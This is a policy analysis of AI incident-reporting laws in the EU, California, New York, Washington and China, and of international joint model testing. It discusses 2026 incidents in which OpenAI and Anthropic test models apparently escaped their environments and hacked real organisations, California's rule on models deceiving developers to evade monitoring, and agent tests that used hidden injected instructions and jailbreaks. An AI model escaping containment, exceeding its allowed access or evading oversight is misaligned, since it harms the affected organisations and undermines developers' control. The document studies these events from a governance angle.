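| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, and 5 for cyberattacks | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |
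| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace office |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |
| Models in testing | Disputed | Covered | Covered | No separate rule |

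### The EU's five-day deadline

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Their providers must assess and reduce large-scale risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Freshfields points out that this reporting duty is separate from the one for high-risk systems, so the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk incidents doesn't explain it.

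The Act doesn't set deadlines in days; those come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules for general-purpose models. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. A shorter deadline for a cyberattack than for a death makes sense because an attack can still be spreading when the report arrives, so the authorities have more to gain from hearing early.

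The reporting period starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the first security alert came on 19 July and that staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so its report would have been due by 29 July, a day before it announced them publicly. Neither company said in its July announcement whether it had reported to the AI Office.

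In Europe, the first report must cover the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report includes an analysis of the root cause and any related near misses. California requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A company that had written the European report could fill in the Californian form in minutes, but one that had completed only the Californian form would need weeks of investigation to write the European report.

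OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also links Meta's models to the summer's hacking incidents. Meta must still report serious incidents without undue delay, but it has not accepted the five-day limit.

The Commission also has a timing problem. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, after most of the incidents. Anthropic's fourth case may be easier to pursue. It happened in January 2026, but the company found it in August, so the duty to report it probably arose after the Commission's enforcement powers began. The model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic later released, so the case doesn't depend on a model that never reached the market.

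### California's higher bar

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a report only after a "critical safety incident". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
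- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The summer's events came nowhere near those thresholds, and nobody was hurt, so deception is the only remaining criterion they might meet.

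OpenAI's models got past controls, but that isn't obviously deception. The attorney general could still argue otherwise. The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot", which would support an argument that it showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's cases look less like deception, since Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide evidence of what it had done. On a plain reading of the law, Anthropic probably had nothing to report in California, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that it didn't either.

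California covers unreleased models much more clearly than the EU does. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a large enough model, whether or not it sells the model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that covers the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. So the office might have known in general terms how OpenAI assessed the dangers of its research models, without having any right to be told that one of them had broken into another company.

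New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, after legislators replaced much of the original with California's text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the act covers the same models as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The incidents listed in Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* are also close to California's four.

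New York's law differs from California's mainly in its 72-hour reporting deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts with California's 15 days. Fines rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. If the summer's incidents had qualified everywhere and New York's law had already been in force, the companies would have faced these dates.

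| | New York | EU Code of Practice | California | Actual public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, aware on 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August | 21 July |
| Anthropic, aware on 24 July | 27 July | 29 July | 8 August | 30 July |

The differences between these deadlines matter less than the differences between the triggers, because New York's shorter deadline would not have affected an incident that nobody has to report.

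Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two state laws but adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Audits could be more useful than incident reports for events like these, because an auditor checking how a company isolates its test environments might find a weakness before a model does, without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

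### 10^25 and 10^26 operations

The laws also differ on which models they cover. Both the EU and the states use the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model as a rough measure of how capable it is. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26.

California and the EU also count computation slightly differently. California adds up the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The EU's count is cumulative too, but the AI Act's preamble includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, which California's definition doesn't mention. Four invented models show the effect, with all figures in units of 10^25 operations.

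| Model | First training run | Later training | Synthetic data | Total in California (limit 10) | Total in the EU (limit 1) | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Neither |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | EU only |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 8 | EU only |
| D | 6 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 12 | Both |

The counting method changes the result only for models near a limit, such as B. The tenfold difference between the limits matters much more, because every model from B to just below D is regulated under the EU's rules but not California's.

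Some of the world's best models are probably in that range. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken under 10^26 operations to train. If Kaplan counted operations the way California does, those models resemble C. The EU very likely presumes they have systemic risk, while the state laws don't treat them as frontier models.

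Anthropic is a frontier developer under California's SB 53 if it has trained, or started to train, even one model with more than 10^26 operations. But the law requires reports only for incidents involving models above that limit, and encourages them for incidents involving smaller models. If Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models in the July disclosure, took less than 10^26 operations to train, Anthropic would have had no duty under SB 53 to report the incident even if it had killed someone.

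A model can also cross the limit gradually. If a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^25 operations and each update adds 1.5 × 10^25, the fourth update brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. That version would be a frontier model in California, even though it might be only slightly better than the third.

Officials in both the EU and California have reason to revisit their thresholds. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only five to 15 providers would fall under it, and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, let providers contest the presumption more easily and consider measures of capability. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model, and must consider thresholds in international standards and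 federal law. Anthropic's disclosure is a good argument for a lower threshold in California.

A compromise threshold would probably not last. Suppose developers need only a third as much computation each year as the year before to reach the same performance. Matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 would then take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029, which is below even the EU's threshold. So raising the EU's threshold would exclude some weak models, but strong ones would also fall outside the rule sooner. Basing the rule on tests of what a model can do would avoid this problem, but governments would then have to agree on the tests.

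### Washington's unpublished rules

Congress has passed no law that requires frontier developers to report incidents. An executive order of June 2026 instead called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. The administration had not published the framework by early November, when The Information reported that it was refusing to release details.

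As far as outsiders can tell, the framework applies when a company is about to release a model and does not cover incidents. It would cover testing in one sense, since the government sees models before customers do. But the model behind most of OpenAI's incident was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so the framework would probably never apply to it. Companies face no known penalty for declining to take part.

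The government has a stronger tool in export controls. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The order applied to one company and to models already on the market, so other developers could not infer a general trigger or deadline from it. Violating export controls can lead to criminal penalties, which none of the incident laws in the first table imposes for a late report. Lawfare argued in October that the order and the testing framework together amount to licensing in practice.

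The order came more than a month before OpenAI's disclosure, so it was not a response to the test incidents. The federal government had already shown that it could take a model off the market in days, but it had no rule requiring developers to tell it about a break-in.

### China's deadlines in hours

China has the shortest deadlines, but they come from general cybersecurity law. Under the Cyberspace Administration's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, and most other network operators have four. Such incidents include leaks of more than a million people's personal data and direct losses above 5 million yuan.

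These rules apply to the operators of affected networks. If a Chinese model broke into a Chinese counterpart of Hugging Face, the platform would have to report the attack, and the developer would have to report it if its own network suffered enough damage. The authorities could learn of a break-in within hours but not discover until much later that an AI model was responsible. Smaller incidents would not reach them. In the most serious of Anthropic's first three cases, the model reached a database with several hundred rows, far below China's reporting threshold for personal data.

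TC260's safety framework sets no reporting deadline, and the filing rules for chatbots don't fill the gap because they exempt internal use.

### Does the AI Act cover tests?

The hardest legal question in Europe is whether the AI Act applies to tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market or in service. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts doubted whether the law covered models in testing, and that some wondered whether it needed updating. The exemption's wording favours the developers, since every incident happened during a test.

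There are good arguments on the other side, though they are stronger for some models than others. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OpenAI's incident, was already on the market. OpenAI had loosened its safeguards for the test, but under the Code a "model" includes versions with few or no safeguards. It would be strange if a company could exempt a regulated product from the rules by removing its safeguards.

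A second argument concerns models that a company plans to sell. Providers that follow the Code assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported a similar view, that the Act already covers Anthropic's Mythos from pre-training onwards if Anthropic plans to sell it in the EU. On this argument, the Act could cover the tests on Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. That may be hard to reconcile with the exemption, unless the duty to manage risk begins during development but becomes enforceable only once the model is on sale.

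Neither argument works well for models that stay inside the company. OpenAI's prototype and one of Anthropic's models were for internal research and were not on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and critics could argue that breaking into a real company counts as such testing. But real-world testing in the Act means a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and both companies had meant their models to stay inside a simulation.

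Scholars had noticed before the incidents that the boundary was unclear. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) reviews the Act's exceptions for scientific research, product development and open source, and warns researchers that the law may cover more of their work than they expect. The critics of 2026 have the opposite concern, that research is regulated too little. It would be hard to write an exemption clear enough to satisfy both these critics and those who fear overregulation.

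### What the authorities did

The Commission acted before it had settled this question. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported on 1 August that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies. Its enforcement powers began the next day. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that the most advanced providers must address. Rules on how the Commission runs its investigations came into force on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can specify how a provider must give it access to a model and can appoint independent experts, while the provider may see the file and reply to preliminary findings.

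Borak reported that by late August the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission did not name the recipients and skipped some developers because it was already in close contact with them. The European Commission says that on 9 October it convened its panel of independent scientists for a special meeting on loss of control.

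The AI Office then sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that these could open that month or slip to January, and that the Commission would say only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had hit any organisations based in the EU.

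The Commission seems to have found a way around the exemption. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then argue that a provider with regulated models on the market had neglected a risk it should have assessed, without having to prove that the escape itself broke the law. That argument is plausible for OpenAI, which had GPT-5.6 Sol on sale, but a court might still ask how a model that nobody could buy posed a risk to the European market.

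The AI Act allows much larger fines than the American states do. A developer with €20 billion a year in worldwide sales could face a fine of up to €600 million under the Act, compared with $1 million for each violation in California.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC's power to act against unfair or deceptive practices has no compute threshold or list of reportable incidents, and it applies whether or not a model was on sale. But it depends on what a company told the public, so a developer that had kept quiet about its safety would be harder to accuse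 of deception than one that had published detailed promises and broken them.

The two agencies were investigating the same companies over some of the same events under different laws. The documents might well overlap, but a finding in Brussels that OpenAI managed risk badly would not prove in Washington that it had misled consumers.

### One safety framework for several regulators

Developers' safety frameworks come closest to a document shared across jurisdictions. In its framework, a company explains how it tests models for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it adds when it finds them. The Code of Practice, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all require one, so a large developer can write a single text and use most of it for all three. METR (2025), an organisation that tests frontier models, has published a framework outline that marks which parts come from the Code or the AI Act. The outline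 also includes sections on preparing for incidents, keeping records and publishing documents, which a state regulator would recognise.

| Subject | EU Code of Practice | California |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of danger | Risk tiers, with reasons for treating a given risk as acceptable | Thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe |
| Safeguards | Those needed at each tier | Those applied once an assessment shows a danger |
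| Forecasts | When the company expects a model to pass its highest tier so far | Not required |
| Outsiders | Whether outside bodies, including governments, influence decisions | Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards |
| Changes | A log of what changed and why | Yearly review, with reasons for major changes within 30 days |
| Readers | The AI Office, and the public where a summary is needed to reduce risk | The public, with redactions for secrets and security |

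The requirements overlap heavily in substance as well as headings, because a capability threshold that satisfies California should also work as a tier under the Code. A company would still have to add forecasts for the EU and publish more of the text for California. Its Californian framework must also explain how it uses national and international standards, so it could refer to the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

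But the same sentence has different legal effects in each place. In California a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, even if the framework promised more than the law required. This gives companies a reason to promise less or write vaguely. The Code reduces that incentive by requiring a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the AI Office can judge against what other companies do.

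An early dispute over SB 53 shows how a vague safety framework can help the developer that wrote it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against a model going rogue once it posed a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the model had reached that level and that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

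Several regulators can also use outside investigations of the incidents. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a report on OpenAI's incident in August, and Anthropic has given METR access to its transcripts and staff. The AI Office, the FTC and California's attorney general could all read the published findings, although none has to accept them.

California may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own incident reporting rule if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. New York's financial regulator can also approve federal rules as an alternative, according to Davis Polk. Neither state can accept a European report on the same terms, so if a model caused a death, OpenAI would have to file a report in California even if it had already sent the AI Office a full account.

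The federal alternative doesn't exist yet, but the White House's accord with six developers could lead to one. The accord may produce a self-regulatory body, perhaps like the one that writes rules for American stockbrokers and fines those who break them. The body could set one definition of an incident and one reporting deadline for its members. But a private body's rules are not a federal law, regulation or guidance document, so California couldn't accept them unless a federal agency adopted them. The rules would also bind only the companies that joined, so a seventh developer could have the same incident and not have to report it to the body.

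## Joint testing and reporting among governments

A regulator that receives an incident report has to decide whether the developer's account of its model is right, and few governments have the staff and equipment to check alone. Since 2024, ten jurisdictions have been working on common ways to test models: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

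### The Network and its new name

Nine of the ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Kenya joined them when the network launched in San Francisco that November. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes its members as technical organisations. Most, such as the British and American institutes, test models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. The EU's member is the AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act. Swift (2024) reported in *Need for global AI safety-testing harmony voiced at initial meeting* that participants at the first meeting wanted common testing methods so that companies would not face a "patchwork" of national regimes.

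In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits "safety", a word the United States had dropped from its own institute's name six months earlier. The technical work changed less, because the Network had concentrated on how to measure models since its first exercise.

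### Three joint tests

The Network had published three joint exercises by November 2026.

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October and November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and general questions in 14 languages | United States, UK, Singapore |
| Languages, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards against five kinds of harm, in ten languages | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia |
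| Agents, July 2025: fraud and data leaks | One closed and one open model, unnamed | Tasks with simulated tools, in nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| Agents, July 2025: cybersecurity | Two open models, unnamed | Hacking puzzles | UK, EU, Australia |

The pilot showed that competent testers can easily get different results from the same model. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that on school mathematics problems Singapore first measured 89.9% correct answers and the United States 96.4%. A regulator who saw only those numbers might have concluded that one country had tested a weaker model. The institutes shared their code and output logs and traced the gap to how the software extracted the answer from the model's text and the limit on that text's length. Singapore's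 corrected score was 96.2%, and the UK's was 94.8%.

The institutes could not fix the gap in reading comprehension scores the same way, because nobody had made a mistake. The model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. The Americans had spent longer on their instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The American score is closer to what the model can do with help, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get. Both are useful, but comparing them directly would mislead a government.

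The second exercise relied on judgements about harm instead of scores. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime and gave them to two language models. A third model then judged whether each response was acceptable, as did native speakers at the institutes. On average, the speakers accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules.

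The automated judge was often too lenient. Among 400 Japanese responses from one model, the speakers found 81 unacceptable, and the judge flagged only 41 of those. In one case, the model was asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. It explained what the test needs and recommended consulting a lawyer first. The judge accepted the response because it contained a warning, while the speaker rejected it because the details seemed to encourage the test.

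Human annotators also disagreed with each other. A French and an English annotator saw similar responses about disabling copyright enforcement, but only the French one thought they gave usable instructions. Canada's institute found a legal difference as well. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a helpful answer broke no law there. China's content rules cause the same problem on a larger scale. However, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and the other languages arose because the model had given a different answer.

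### Testing agents

The third exercise covered agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the strand on fraud and data leaks, in which each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. A third group was ambiguous, such as sending private information to one of two people with the same name.

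The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. These low pass rates reflect both safety and competence, because an agent failed if it carried out even part of a harmful task, refused a harmless one, or could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Each language had only 156 tasks, each run once, so the overall patterns matter more than the exact percentages.

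Automated judges did worse on agent tasks than on chat responses. One judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, and disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In several cases, an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask for more information. The annotators counted this as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent had not finished the task.

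The cybersecurity strand examined the more practical question of how much the testers' own choices affect the result. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia first ran the same two sets of puzzles with the same settings, then each varied something. Changing the agent's instructions or taking away one of its tools made no significant difference. Making the output more random lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. One model used up its computing allowance on 81% of the harder puzzles it failed, yet doubling the allowance hardly helped. Running each puzzle ten times instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty. Findings like these are probably the most useful result of joint testing so far, because they let a small institute halve its testing budget without worrying that its results are less reliable.

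The members do not share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the documented role of every member and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools for the third exercise and annotated the Kiswahili results, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three exercises. There is no such record for Canada either, so national wealth does not explain the pattern. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role, but an institute that cannot repeat a test has to trust the reported result.

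The United States co-led the pilot, but the reports on the other two exercises do not list it as a participant. The cybersecurity strand still used a version of one puzzle set that the US center had written.

### What the members agree on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the Network published in February 2026. The Network agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, check the quality of their results, state the uncertainty, and report enough for others to repeat the work. They should describe each evaluation separately, put the main findings in plain language, and consider different languages and cultures. They should also decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, which is the choice behind the reading comprehension gap.

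The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of this into instructions in its first best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which members completed for their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The document is for third-party evaluators, the outside firms and institutes that test other people's models. If Lanyard hired one to test the language model behind its hiring tool, the evaluator would go through roughly these steps.

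1. Define the purpose. The document itself uses hiring as an example, since an employer may care more about not missing strong candidates or more about filtering out weak ones.
2. Choose existing tests that measure the right thing, are neither too easy nor too hard, and are unlikely to have been in the model's training data.
3. Divide the test questions into three separate sets. With 200 questions, the evaluator might explore with four, adjust its prompts on 146 and save 50 for the final result.
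4. Run the test several times, and check any automated judge against human judgements on a sample.
5. Keep the full logs, with the model version, provider and settings.
6. Read the transcripts for signs that the model cheated or noticed that it was in a test.

The third step prevents the evaluator from refining its prompts on the same questions it reports results for, a common error that would make Lanyard's model look better than it is. The fifth step would have shortened the search for the cause of Singapore's low mathematics score.

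The agreement also extends American guidance to other countries, because the document builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated evaluations, and refers readers to it for detail. Institutes in Tokyo, Nairobi and Paris have therefore endorsed a text based on a NIST draft, which is an unusually direct convergence of methods. The document also notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, so a developer who followed the guidance would have a head start on complying with the Code.

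The document's omissions matter more for frontier AI. It does not cover red-teaming (in which testers attack a model's safeguards), tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it perfectly, get the same score on a test of biological knowledge, and disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

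The members also listed five questions in February that they had not settled:

- whether evaluators should work from a "risk model", an explicit theory of how a capability could lead to harm
- what to prioritise when money, time and staff are short
- which information to publish and which to withhold
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI system as well as the model inside it

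UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three answers that individual members have since offered. Singapore's institute recommends realistic environments for testing whole systems. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible, except for details such as data on weapons or successful jailbreaks. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to begin with the decision that the result will inform. These recommendations do not conflict, but the members have not agreed on them as joint positions. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

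### Whether anyone has to use the results

Neither the joint tests nor the best practice document appears to bind any regulator. The document advises evaluators and places no duty on the authorities who read their reports. The AI Office could treat a well-documented test from Singapore as persuasive, but it could equally order its own.

A regulator could not use the institutes' published results to demand that a particular company fix its model. The language exercise named its two models but not which score belonged to which, and the agent exercise did not name its models at all. Withholding these details was sensible for research into methods and probably made members more willing to take part. The named models were also open for anyone to download, so the exercises did not test whether governments can share access to an unreleased model, which they would need to do before a dangerous release.

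### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Governments can also compare what companies disclose. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The code lists 11 actions, including finding and reducing risks before release and reporting a model's limits. In February 2025 the OECD opened a framework for companies to report publicly how they follow the code.

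The framework is a questionnaire with seven parts:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- transparency about advanced systems
- governance and incident management
- labelling and tracing AI-generated content
- research on safety
- benefits to people and the world

Twenty organisations answered in the first round, in spring 2025. They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, a large group of Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu, and some much smaller organisations. No Chinese developer took part. Having companies from several countries answer the same questionnaire is a gain, because each would otherwise describe its work under its own headings.

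The answers are only loosely comparable. Most questions are open, so companies reply in prose, and the framework sets no common threshold or unit of measurement. Two developers could both truthfully report that they bring in outsiders to attack their models, even if one used five people for a week and the other used fifty people for three months. The OECD does not audit the practices that companies describe. Readers can therefore use these reports to see whether a company has thought about a subject, but the reports are a poor basis for ranking companies by safety.

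The Network's guidance could supply some of what is missing. If the questionnaire asked for the number of attempts per task, the model version and which safeguards were on, readers could at least tell whether two tests measured the same thing. Companies might then answer fewer questions, since the framework is voluntary and precise answers are easier to criticise.

### Agreements between two countries

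Two governments can share more with each other than a group of ten can, because each has only one partner to trust. The United States and the UK signed a memorandum on AI safety in April 2024, and by the end of that year their institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. Neither model was open, so the institutes had a kind of access that the Network has not reported in any of its exercises.

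The UK and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists three areas of work. The two countries will collaborate on interoperable security standards so that each can recognise good practice in the other. They will share more information, using Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reports. Their institutes will hold regular exchanges on new capabilities, risks and evaluation methods.

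The second area is the most useful for frontier risks, because an institute that discovers how to make a model help with a cyberattack cannot publish the method. The other commitments are weaker. The governments will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the announcement does not say that either will accept the other's test results. The Five Eyes channels also exclude most of the Network, including France, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Close partnerships can therefore widen the gap between members with access to confidential findings about a model and those that see only what the institutes publish.

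### Channels that include China

China is not a member of the Network, the G7 or the OECD. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, nevertheless finds growing agreement across jurisdictions that current evaluations fall short, even though China, the EU and the United States regulate differently. If so, testing is a more promising subject than law for talks with China.

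The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence, and the Dialogue lets all member states discuss governance at meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can write binding rules or inspect models. The American position limits them further. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

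In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, likely to be based in Shanghai. It could give developing countries more say than they have in the Network, where Kenya is the only African member. But if it attracted mainly countries that already use Chinese technology and standards, it could become a second centre of AI governance, with the Network's members and China's partners testing models differently.

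A newer initiative started with two smaller countries. In September 2026 Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations, and more than 20 countries backed it, including Canada and Singapore. Singapore's Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, made a more detailed case three days later at a Singapore forum on ties with China. Tan argued that countries need not "regulate AI in the same way", and Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, reports three areas where he thought they could agree:

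- credible ways to evaluate models, with more consistency in what testers measure
- the point at which a dangerous capability should trigger extra safeguards
- reporting of serious incidents, through channels that stay open "even when competition is intense"

This list is realistic, and the first item is the easiest. China's TC260 and the Network's members already worry about many of the same behaviours, such as models that perform differently when they notice a test, and neither side would have to change a law to compare methods. Agreeing on triggers is harder because they would determine when companies have to stop. Sharing incident reports is hardest because a report about a model's escape may also reveal how to attack the developer, and governments would be sending it to a rival.

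In one small example of cooperation across that divide, Singapore's central bank is working with Mastercard, Visa and Ant International, which grew out of China's Ant Group, on common ways to identify AI agents that make payments. The companies run competing networks, but all of them lose money if an agent can pretend to be somebody else's. Governments similarly share an interest in knowing whether a model has escaped, but they have far less practice in acting on that interest.

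The G20, which includes both the United States and China, offers another opportunity. The UK holds the presidency in 2027, and the Cabinet Office reports that Prime Minister Burnham has promised to make AI central to it.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Many of the same governments are also working together to reduce their dependence on China. On 15 November 2026 the US State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, part of an American initiative called Pax Silica. An early report, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), reported nine signatories. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report on the department's statement, lists ten: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. The European Commission,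 Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign similar declarations that week.

The declaration concerns the supply of AI rather than its safety. The signatories agree to rely less on single suppliers and to respond together to economic pressure and disruptions. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes protecting critical technology supply chains as a "shared endeavour" under the deal. The deal covers everything from software and raw materials to ports and power systems, and includes plans for five working groups on subjects such as innovation policy, AI in key industries and the security of technology. It has no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China. Some EU countries still worry that its broad terms could restrict their own technology policy.

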